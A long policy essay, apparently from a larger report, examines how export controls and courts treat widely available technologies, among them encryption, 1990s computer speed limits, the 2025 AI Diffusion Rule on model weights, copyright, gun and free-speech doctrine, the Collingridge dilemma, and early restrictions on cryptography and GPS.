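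Each entry on the American control list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Encryption hardware normally falls under 5A002 and software under 5D002. Products that meet the note move to 5A992.c or 5D992.c. The bureau explains in *Mass market (Section 740.17)* that this change is "based on the way they are sold". The United States controls these mass-market products only lightly, so they need a licence for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea but not for most of the world.

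Companies can usually export other encryption products under License Exception ENC, a standing permission for anyone who meets its terms. Companies classify most of these products themselves and list them in an annual report, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*. They must ask the government to classify more sensitive items, which include encryption chips, code libraries and "non-standard cryptography", according to the bureau's guidance on *License Exception ENC*.

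### A phone, a browser, a network encryptor and open-source code

A smartphone meets the Cryptography Note easily. Shops sell it to anyone at an advertised price, and the buyer can set it up alone but cannot easily replace the cipher that protects the stored data. It therefore counts as 5A992.c, although its encryption is far stronger than anything officials would have let companies export freely in 1995. Export Law Blog quotes an official example of a car that also escapes control because its only strong encryption is in a built-in phone that would qualify by itself.

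A web browser qualifies for the same reasons and is classified as 5D992.c. If the company also lets anyone download it for free, the browser is no longer subject to the export rules once the company has classified it. Netscape, by contrast, had to limit its public download to 40-bit keys.

A specialised network encryptor usually does not qualify for the exemption. Suppose a manufacturer sells a bank a machine that encrypts 10 gigabits of traffic a second between its data centres. The machine may use the same AES cipher as a phone, but it remains under 5A002 because the bank has to ask for a price and the manufacturer's engineers install it. License Exception ENC also has stricter terms for network equipment that handles 250 megabits a second or more. The manufacturer must submit the product for classification and wait 30 days before selling it to most of the world, report its sales twice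 a year, and get a licence to supply certain foreign government agencies.

Open-source encryption code would not qualify under the note, because its users can change the cryptography. But once a programmer posts the source code publicly, the export rules no longer cover it or the program built from it. Until the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its encryption rules in March 2021, the programmer had to email the code's web address to the bureau and the NSA. That requirement now applies only to non-standard cryptography, which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods. A company that builds the free code into a product for sale must still classify the product.

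The extra step existed because officials never gave encryption software the full exemption that other published software has. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list entry for 5D002 says that encryption software is controlled "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". Officials could describe model weights in the same way, so the exemption for published weights is a policy that the bureau could try to narrow with a new regulation, though it would probably have to defend that regulation in court.

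### Foreign availability as a legal test

Under American export rules, an item has foreign availability if it is comparable in quality to the controlled one, the country in question can actually get it from outside the United States, and the supply is large enough to make the American control ineffective. A company can submit evidence of this to the Commerce Department. If the department agrees, it must normally lift the control, unless the President decides that doing so would harm national security. In that case, the government tries to persuade the foreign suppliers to impose their own controls.

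The President can also exclude a whole class of goods from the test. When Bill Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, he excluded them from the foreign-availability rules, arguing that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. Foreign competition therefore contributed to the later relaxation as a political and economic argument, but it gave companies no legal right they could enforce.

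The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is milder. It states as policy that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when the item is widely available from foreign sources, but it doesn't forbid such controls.

The definition suits physical goods better than files. If a single foreign factory makes a few dozen advanced machine tools a year, it cannot meet a large country's demand, so an American control may still work. A model's weights are available in "sufficient quantity" as soon as one developer uploads them, which leaves only comparable quality open to dispute.

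### Computer speed limits in the 1990s

Export controls on fast computers relied on a fixed speed threshold while the market kept moving. The government wanted to keep certain countries from getting machines that could help design nuclear weapons or break codes. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from the design of a computer's processors. Until 1994 it defined a supercomputer as one that reached 195 MTOPS, then raised the threshold to 1,500.

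In October 1995 the Clinton administration set separate limits for about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Computers above these speeds needed a licence. The limits then rose repeatedly:

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
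| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit grew 27-fold in a little over six years. Congress made it harder for the limit to keep up with new computers. In late 1997 it required companies to notify the government before exporting anything above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and it made the President wait 180 days for any increase in that level to take effect. In autumn 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer popular with graphic designers, exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Apple made a television advertisement showing the machine surrounded by tanks.

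Officials made these increases because they accepted that they could no longer stop foreign buyers from getting the faster computers, which were still as useful as before for designing weapons. Many companies made ordinary processors and sold them through numerous dealers, and a buyer could link several permitted machines to do the work of a forbidden one.

However, governments can sometimes control products that are already widely sold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that were already on the commercial market. Very few firms could design or make such chips, so Chinese buyers could not easily switch to an equally good foreign supplier. The number of independent producers seems to have mattered more than the number of customers or uses.

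### The moving threshold of the AI Diffusion Rule

The 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for closed model weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose that threshold partly because it reasoned that weights below it were already on computers around the world and that foreign developers offered similar models, so control "would be ineffective". The entry also applied to closed weights that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American rules, so a developer in Abu Dhabi could have needed an American licence to send its own model to a third country.

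Two notes narrowed the entry. Note 1 excluded published weights, whatever their size. It also excluded weights that a company produced by training published weights further, as long as the added training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That limit could rise as published models improved.

Note 2 was meant to avoid the problem that had undermined the computer limits by raising the threshold without a new decision each time. It released any closed model trained with fewer operations than developers would need to match the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. If someone published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed weights trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need a licence, although they were above the original threshold. The bureau argued that nobody would have a reason to steal or divert a closed model that was weaker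 than a free one. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ operations, so Note 2 had no effect at first.

The number of training operations is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, so Note 2 could have worked badly. If researchers learned to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, the figure in the example would fall to 3 × 10²⁵. The closed weights could then remain controlled even though a free model matched them.

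The rule is no longer in force, though its status was long unclear. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the rule remained law until the department formally repealed it. The GAO also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

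The bureau completed the repeal on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and said it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed ECCN 4E091, although some provisions on chips remain. The American control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights.

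### A downloadable model, stolen weights and a hosted service

| | Under the AI Diffusion Rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Closed weights that a thief sends abroad | Unlicensed export if above the threshold | No list entry, but still probably subject to the general export rules |
| Hosted service | No new restriction | Uncertain |

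Export rules exempt published software and technology, meaning anything the public can get and is free to share. Posting it on a public web page is enough. Most open-weight models clearly qualify, but a developer who made users promise not to share the file might not be able to rely on this exemption.

Theft does not change the classification of closed weights. If an employee sells a copy to one foreign buyer, the weights remain unpublished and the sale is an export. With ECCN 4E091 gone, the weights probably fall under EAR99, the residual category for items that are subject to the rules but not on the list. EAR99 exports generally need no licence unless they go to embargoed countries or banned customers, or are for certain military or weapons-related uses. The government can also require a particular company to get a licence by sending it a letter. Prosecutors could charge the employee with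 stealing trade secrets whether or not the sale needed a licence.

The law is less clear if the thief posts the weights publicly. In March 2023 someone did this with the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. The definition of "published" depends on whether the public can get the file freely and doesn't mention the owner's consent. A leak therefore arguably takes the weights outside export control, though a court might be reluctant to let a thief benefit. Under Note 2, a leak of the best closed model might even have ended export controls on all the weaker ones.

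A customer of a hosted service never receives the weights, so whether export law applies depends on whether access counts as an export. That question has been in dispute since June 2026. For rented computing power, the November rule narrows but does not abandon the bureau's earlier view that remote access is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

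A version of the Cryptography Note for AI would fit hosted services better than open weights. Anyone can subscribe to a hosted service online at a listed price and start using it without help, but they can change the model only as far as the provider allows. An open-weight model would fail the condition that users cannot easily change how it works, since anyone can fine-tune it. It would still need the separate exemption for published material.

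### Reasons to classify by availability

Export rules exempt widely available items mainly because controlling them would be futile. If a hostile government can download a model from a public website, requiring a licence for an equally capable closed model hardly slows it down. This argument is strong when the free version is a good substitute and nobody can stop its distribution, as was true of basic encryption by the late 1990s.

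Futile controls also cost sellers money, because sellers have to check customers, wait for approvals and keep records while foreign competitors supply the same customers without delay. A shop that sells thousands of phones a day could not investigate every buyer, and a small software company might give up foreign sales. The bureau cited such costs when it wrote Note 2, which was meant to spare developers of closed models a burden with no security benefit.

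Availability is also relatively easy to check. A company knows whether it sells a product in shops or posts it on a public site, but may have little idea what a criminal could do with the product. Without clear rules, programmers might delete harmless features to avoid trouble, as some did in the 1990s.

Widely available products are often broadly useful. Phones and browsers reached the mass market because people found many uses for them, so the Cryptography Note mostly exempts products whose restriction would inconvenience many people. This connection is rough, and it is weakest for products that their makers give away.

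### Objections to classifying by availability

Anyone can publish something harmful that has few good uses. Once someone posts ransomware source code, it is as easy to download as a spreadsheet. The chemical weapons treaty handles this better because its controls depend on a chemical's danger as well as the scale of its commercial use.

The availability of a model's weights is also poor evidence of how broadly useful the model is. Evo 2, a DNA model, has a narrow set of uses, but its published weights need no licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of a leading closed model even if hundreds of millions of people used the model every day through its hosted service.

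A developer can also exempt its own model by publishing the weights. Under the 2025 rule, an American company needed a licence, which the bureau would probably refuse, to send its largest closed model to one carefully vetted partner in India, but it could post the same weights for the whole world without one. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such exemptions made the rule "largely symbolic". That is a fair criticism for developers who want to publish anyway, but it goes too far for companies that earn their money from closed models, since they would lose most of their advantage by publishing the weights.

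The futility argument applies to copies that are already in circulation. Before a developer releases a new model, nobody else has it, and a control could still prevent or delay its spread. Control is unlikely to work after that, because developers cannot withdraw published weights. An exemption for everything published therefore gives up the most important decision, which is whether to allow a model's release. The bureau planned to monitor open models, but a dangerous model could already be public by the time monitoring revealed the danger.

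Note 2 went further and let one publisher's release end control over other companies' models. In July 2026, AKE Group's *China* (2026) reported that independent evaluators had ranked Kimi K3 third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. If the bureau had been enforcing Note 2 as described, the release of Kimi K3's weights could have removed controls on the weights of Opus 4.8 and every weaker closed model. But Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models in tests of cyberattack ability. A combined score can hide such a gap, so releasing a model that was good at general work could have ended control over one that was much better at hacking.

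A foreign government could use this mechanism deliberately. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that China's support for open weights takes advantage of the fact that the United States lacks legal tools to regulate them. They expect Beijing to introduce security reviews for the most advanced models and to keep the most sensitive ones at home. If so, China would control its own releases while those releases weakened American controls. The United States could remove this weakness by not tying its threshold to foreign models, but it would then burden its own companies even where a free Chinese model was just as good.

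Even a threshold that follows open models can give defenders some time. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open models were between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In cyber capability, the gap was only a few months by July 2026. Control over a closed model's weights might therefore have lasted less than a year, but that could still be long enough for defenders to use the model to find and repair serious flaws. If the threshold were based on dangerous abilities instead of a combined score, officials would be less likely to lift controls early because of an open model that an attacker could not use as a substitute.

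## How courts weigh lawful uses of a restricted thing

Officials can narrow an export exemption when they choose, so developers and users who object to a restriction on weights may end up in court, where they would probably argue that it stops too much lawful activity. American judges consider lawful uses in copyright, gun and free-speech cases, but how much lawful use they require varies widely. Some of the rules from these cases would bind a court in a case about weights, while others are only analogies.

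### Video recorders and file-sharing

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony because people were using its Betamax video recorder to tape television programmes. Sony had copied nothing itself, so the studios argued that it was responsible for its customers' copying, a claim known as contributory infringement. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). The majority borrowed a rule from patent law that lets a company sell an ordinary product with lawful uses even if it knows that some buyers will use it to infringe a patent. They held that a company may likewise sell copying equipment that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

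The majority was concerned about people outside the lawsuit. If Sony had been liable for selling recorders, the studios would in effect have controlled who could buy one. The studios' programmes made up well under 10% of what was on television, but their victory would also have affected everyone who made or watched the rest.

A fairly small amount of lawful use can be enough. People mainly used the Betamax to record a programme and watch it later, which the Court held to be lawful even without the copyright owner's permission. The Court also relied on recordings that copyright owners did not object to, such as those of sports and religious broadcasts. Justice Breyer (2005), in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.*, put these at only about 9% of all recordings and thought they would have been sufficient on their own. He also argued that the word "capable" covers plausible future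 uses. The video rental industry, for instance, grew up around the recorder, though the 1984 decision did not mention it.

The 2005 case was about Grokster and StreamCast, two companies that gave away software for swapping files between users' computers. An expert for the film studios estimated that 75% of the files on Grokster infringed copyright and another 15% probably did. The studios wanted the Court to withdraw protection from any product used "principally" for infringement, but the justices declined to set a figure. Instead they ruled that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, whatever else the product can do. The majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, cites as evidence that both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-swapping service then facing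 lawsuits, that neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and that both earned more from advertising the more people used the software.

In March 2026 the Court made such claims even harder to win. It overturned a $1 billion verdict that music companies had won against the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve customers it knew were repeat infringers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a company is now liable only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it.

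These decisions bind any American court that hears a copyright claim against a developer over what users did with its weights. A general model would pass the *Sony* test easily. A developer who fine-tuned a model to reproduce one studio's cartoon characters, and advertised it for that purpose, would be in much the same position as Grokster.

*Sony* is only an analogy for a government ban on weights, because the justices were deciding how far judges should extend liability that Congress had not written into the Copyright Act. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could change the result. In 1998 Congress banned distributing tools that break copy protection. A federal appeals court upheld that ban in 2001 against a man who had posted code for unlocking DVDs, even though someone who had bought a disc could use the code for lawful purposes.

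A government could also answer that the *Sony* test ignores the size of the harm. The test may be acceptable when the harm is unpaid copying, for which courts can award money, but it is much less suitable for a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus.

### Weapons in common use

The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right to keep and bear arms. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down Washington's ban on keeping handguns at home. The majority held that the right covers weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes such as self-defence, but not "dangerous and unusual" ones. Handguns qualified because Americans overwhelmingly chose them to defend their homes, even though they were also popular with criminals.

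*Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016) extended this reasoning to newer weapons. Jaime Caetano carried a stun gun for protection against a violent former boyfriend and was convicted under a state ban. The Massachusetts court upheld the conviction, partly because stun guns did not exist when the amendment was adopted. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and sent the case back without deciding whether stun guns were in common use. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that they were, because Americans had bought hundreds of thousands of them and could legally own them in most states.

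The common-use test favours a government that bans something early over one that waits for evidence of harm. Judge Frank Easterbrook pointed out this problem in *Friedman v. Highland Park* (2015), in which the appeals court upheld a Chicago suburb's ban on certain semi-automatic rifles and large magazines. He wrote that it would be absurd to let a government ban a weapon because few people own it, if few people own it because of the ban. Civilian machine guns are rare largely because Congress taxed and registered them in 1934 and stopped the sale of new ones in 1986, while semi-automatic rifles are common because most states did not ban them.

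Supporters of the test can reply that what people have bought and used is better evidence of usefulness than a judge's prediction. That is reasonable for products that have been on sale for years, but it doesn't help courts assess a product that nobody has yet been able to buy. In 2022 the Supreme Court told lower courts to judge gun laws by historical tradition, but it kept the idea of common use, so the objection to the test still applies.

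Courts use the common-use test to interpret a right to weapons, so it does not bind a court deciding about model weights. As an analogy, it would favour open-weight models that businesses already rely on, but would not help unreleased models. A government could answer that the Constitution specifically protects arms and has no equivalent clause for software. It could also cite another of Easterbrook's examples, the Thompson submachine gun, which Congress restricted even though it had been common in Chicago during Prohibition.

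### Narrow tailoring and proportionality

Courts weigh lawful activity more directly in free-speech cases. When an American law restricts speech because of its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. When a law has another aim and burdens speech only incidentally, judges apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to have an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and to burden substantially no more speech than necessary. This fit between the aim and the burden is called narrow tailoring.

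*Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) shows that a thing's range of lawful uses can decide a case. The state had barred registered sex offenders from social networks that children could join. The Supreme Court struck the law down, despite the undisputed importance of protecting children, because people also used these sites to follow the news, look for work and argue about politics. A ban on contacting children would not have restricted those uses.

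In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States, where it had about 170 million users. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, and they applied intermediate scrutiny. They accepted the government's aim of keeping users' data from China, and noted that a sale would let the app continue. So a very large number of lawful users may not be enough to defeat a restriction based on a specific security concern, especially if the law lets the lawful use continue in some way.

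European courts apply a similar test called proportionality. They ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, whether something milder would work, and whether the gain justifies the burden on people's rights. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites, a service that hosts web pages, because one page on it allegedly insulted the memory of Atatürk. The block also cut off a student's unrelated academic site. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the block violated his freedom of expression, partly because the Turkish judges had not considered how it would affect other users or whether they could block only the offending page.

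European governments must act proportionately whenever they limit a protected right, but a developer would first have to show that such a right covers publishing weights. If the developer succeeded, a ban on all open weights would be harder to defend than a restriction based on a capability test. The government could argue that no milder measure would work, which is most convincing where lawful and harmful uses are hard to separate, as in cybersecurity. Judges would still have to weigh the loss to lawful users in the last step of the European proportionality test.

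### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, narrow tailoring protects the publication of weights only if the First Amendment covers it, which is unsettled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) calls the answer unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. People who think weights are speech often rely on *Bernstein v. United States*, in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, challenged the encryption export rules. In 1999 two of three appeals judges held that the program's source code was speech, because cryptographers use such code to explain ideas to each other. They expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the dispute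 ended first. The decision therefore binds no court, though judges elsewhere have adopted parts of its reasoning.

Weights resemble object code more than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of numbers, and that they serve mainly to make a machine do something. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also regard sharing weights as conduct. An essay in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are models of human expression, so there is a case for applying strict scrutiny to restrictions on them.

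A recent ruling on printable guns strengthens the government's position. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm, and the company Defense Distributed sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the appeals court that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Judges must look at who is communicating with whom, how people use the code, and for what purpose. Krause compared code to aeronautical charts, which contain information but have been treated by courts as products, like a compass.

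The judges dismissed the case because the company had not explained what its files expressed, so they did not decide whether gun files are speech. In April they refused to rehear it, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. The decision binds federal trial courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Another appeals court, whose region includes Ohio and Michigan, held in 2000 that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement.

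Users might have a better claim than developers. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on sharing weights could violate people's rights if it kept them from using a model, just as a state could not ban a video game merely because the game's object code is not speech. A wide range of lawful uses, as in *Sony*, would matter here because people use general models to write, translate and do research. But most of them use hosted models, and a government could argue that hosted access is an adequate substitute for the weights. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) adds that courts apply less strict review to restrictions on tools that help people speak than to restrictions on speech itself.

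A restriction could survive even if a court ruled that weights are speech. In the DVD case, the judges agreed that the First Amendment covered the code but upheld the ban because it targeted what the code could do. A government could defend a capability limit in the same way. A licensing system would be harder to defend, because courts distrust any requirement to get official permission before speaking. They usually insist on clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge.

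### Informational materials and emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 allows the President to block dealings with foreign countries and companies after declaring a national emergency. Most American sanctions depend on it. Congress added an exemption, the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and widened it in 1994. Under it, the President may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The exemption covers materials in any format, whether or not anyone pays for them, and the statute's examples include publications, films, artworks and compact discs.

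This exemption binds any court that reviews a ban made under IEEPA. It covers informational materials regardless of how broadly useful they are. The dispute would be over whether weights count as informational materials, which no court has decided. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a litigant has invoked the exemption against the June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models.

Suppose the President used IEEPA to forbid Americans to download a free Chinese model. The developer receives no payment and provides no service, so the only thing to prohibit would be the import of the file. Stout (2026) warns in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that such a ban would conflict with IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on in 2020 when they blocked parts of the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions,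 not videos. The judges replied that cutting off the app would regulate the videos indirectly.

The government could answer that people watch videos but only run weights, so weights are a working part of a machine and not information in the ordinary sense. It could also avoid the question by restricting something other than the file, such as federal purchasing or paid hosting. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions are the most likely to survive in court.

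The government could instead use the statute behind export controls, which has no exemption for informational materials. But Stout points out that putting a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List would not stop an American from downloading its published model, because the list restricts what Americans supply to the laboratory. Congress could also pass a new law, as it did against TikTok in 2024, and the IEEPA exemption would not apply. A challenger would then have to rely on the Constitution, and the case would depend on the unsettled question of whether publishing weights is speech.

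## Restricting a technology before its legitimate uses spread

A government that restricts a widely used technology can expect lawsuits, angry voters and, if the technology is digital, copies that nobody can recall. This is a reason to act while the technology is new, when few people depend on it, no established industry lobbies to protect it, and officials can deal with a handful of laboratories instead of millions of owners. But at that stage nobody knows how useful or harmful the technology will turn out to be.

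### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people at first know too little about a technology's harmful effects to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In 1900, for example, a city could easily have kept cars out, but few people could have predicted the smog and traffic deaths that followed. By 1960 the effects were obvious, but many people had bought homes they could reach only by car.

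Collingridge advised governments to keep several options open and to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, not to restrict every new technology. Publishing model weights is a hard mistake to correct, though victims will notice if a published model helps criminals. Officials can lift a ban at any time, but they may never discover that it was a mistake, because nobody will know about any useful inventions it prevented.

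### Uses that never develop

The losses from an early restriction are therefore hard to measure. If a government banned language models today, translators and programmers could describe what they had lost, and economists could try to estimate its value. There would have been almost no users to ask if the ban had come in 2018. An early gun ban can similarly keep a weapon from coming into common use.

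Under the American Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, for example, the government can forbid inventors to disclose an invention, and they can claim compensation for the damage. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), defence agencies argued that inventors had suffered no damage if they had designed a product only for the government and the government then did not use it. Without a market, the agencies said, any estimate of the invention's value was speculation. Inventors had filed only 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand secrecy orders.

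The lack of evidence does not mean the loss is large. Most inventions fail, and advocates can always imagine uses, as the planners of nuclear excavation did. Researchers can sometimes estimate the loss by studying a country that did not restrict the technology, or by studying what happens after a restriction ends. Neither method works for a restriction that is worldwide and permanent.

### The value of waiting

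A government can also delay a release and decide after learning more. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It tends to be high when one of the choices is irreversible and useful information will arrive soon.

Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights this year or next, and nobody could recall them afterwards. Users gain $10 billion each year they have the weights. The model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it in either year causes $80 billion of harm. By the end of the first year, tests will show whether it is dangerous.

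Immediate release brings $20 billion of benefits over the two years and $16 billion of expected harm, for a net gain of $4 billion. A permanent ban gains nothing. If the government waits, users lose the first year's benefit, but the government then allows publication only if the model is safe. Waiting is the best policy because it gives an 80% chance of gaining $10 billion, which is worth $8 billion on average.

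If the chance of danger is 10% instead of 20%, immediate release becomes the best policy:

| Expected net gain | 20% chance of danger | 10% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | $8 billion | $9 billion |
| Permanent ban | $0 | $0 |

With these figures, waiting beats immediate release whenever the chance of danger is above one in seven.

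Waiting is valuable here only because the tests are informative. If the government learned nothing from them, it would face the same 20% risk a year later with only one year of benefits left. Releasing the model would then lose $6 billion on average, so the government would keep the ban and gain nothing, whereas releasing it at the start would have gained $4 billion on average. This is a serious problem for a ban if people learn about a technology mainly by using it, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests. A limited release, such as hosted access, can provide some of that experience while the developer keeps the weights.

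The example also depends on officials reconsidering on time. In 1951 Congress let secrecy orders continue without review until six months after the end of the national emergency that President Truman had declared during the Korean War. That emergency legally outlasted the war by about 25 years, so the orders did not need renewal until March 1979.

### The attempt to restrain academic cryptography

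In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to disclose the device's principles only to federal agents, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not justify the order or explain how to appeal it, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled speech.

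The NSA was behind both orders. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. The House Committee on Government Operations later called the order against Davida unjustified. By 1980 the agency had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, was at first puzzled that academics cared about encryption. He told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that the only early buyers of encryption other than governments were drug dealers. Inman went to California to ask the researchers, who told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers. He still thought publication was dangerous, and in 1979 he warned publicly that unrestrained discussion of encryption could seriously damage the agency's work. The agency feared that foreign governments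 would learn that their ciphers were weak and adopt better ones.

Inman first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. An internal NSA history called the proposal "dead on arrival" in Congress. Inman then settled for voluntary review. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel proposed that researchers send papers to the agency when they sent them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, but nobody had to make them.

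Davida was the only member of the study group to dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to distinguish from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found no apparent long-term effect on research. Foley judges that the agency did better by cooperating with academics than by trying to censor them.

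The agency that wanted to restrict the research had not foreseen its civilian uses, but some officials elsewhere already had a good idea of them. In 1977 a programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funded research in the field, named electronic payments and electronic mail in a memo. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) added cash machines, electronic shopping and digital signatures in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department. They predicted that within five to ten years strong encryption would cost almost nothing to build into hardware, and warned that the cost of "forgone opportunities" would rise if policy did not change.

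The attempt achieved little, even though encryption had few civilian users and only a small industry to defend it. The ideas had already spread. In 1977 researchers at MIT offered to send a report on RSA, their new public-key method, to anyone who mailed them a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one. The researchers also had the support of the press, and the First Amendment made a ban on publication legally doubtful. The NSA had more success with commercial products. It tried to persuade IBM to cut the key length of the future DES cipher from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

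The public lost little because the restraints were weak, but the loss could easily have been greater. Ronald Rivest co-invented RSA with a government grant that the NSA had reviewed and approved. In its internal history, the NSA complained that his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Corrigan-Gibbs wrote in 2014 that RSA secured most encrypted internet traffic. If the NSA had blocked the grant, someone else would probably have published the method eventually, but nobody could have calculated how much the public would lose from the delay. A mathematician working for British intelligence had found an equivalent method in 1973, and the public gained nothing from it while it was secret.

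Inman later said that the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared, because few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first. For the same reason, a delay of a year or two would have done civilians little harm. By 2014 he had changed his mind about the policy. He said that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how soon researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's.

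### The degraded GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American military satellites whose signals let a receiver work out where it is. Until May 2000, under a policy called Selective Availability, the government made the public signal less accurate so that enemies could not use it to guide weapons. A civilian receiver could find its position to within about 100 metres, which is often not enough to tell which street a car is on. When the policy ended, the error fell to about 12 metres, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000).

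The restriction made GPS service worse but did not stop its spread. By the mid-1990s GPS had uses "from air traffic control to the Internet" (Pace, Frost and colleagues, *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, 1995). In the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), officials counted more than 4 million users and expected the $8 billion market to double in three years. They knew about uses in shipping, mining and precision farming and expected better accuracy to lead to new ones, but they could not have known that most people would one day carry a receiver in their phone.

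Selective Availability may have given the armed forces an advantage, but civilians could correct for it with differential GPS. A ground station at a known location measures the error in the satellite signals and broadcasts a correction to nearby receivers. This reduced the error to between one and three metres. The US Coast Guard ran such a network for ships, so the government was paying to correct an error it had added itself.

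Users without differential equipment had to accept the poor signal. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) found that other improvements would do little for civilian accuracy while the deliberate error remained. Lopez reported that a study ordered by Congress opposed the policy, partly because it made foreign governments doubt that they could rely on GPS. The government ended the worldwide error once the military had shown that it could separate harmful uses from legitimate ones by degrading the signal in one region without affecting users elsewhere.

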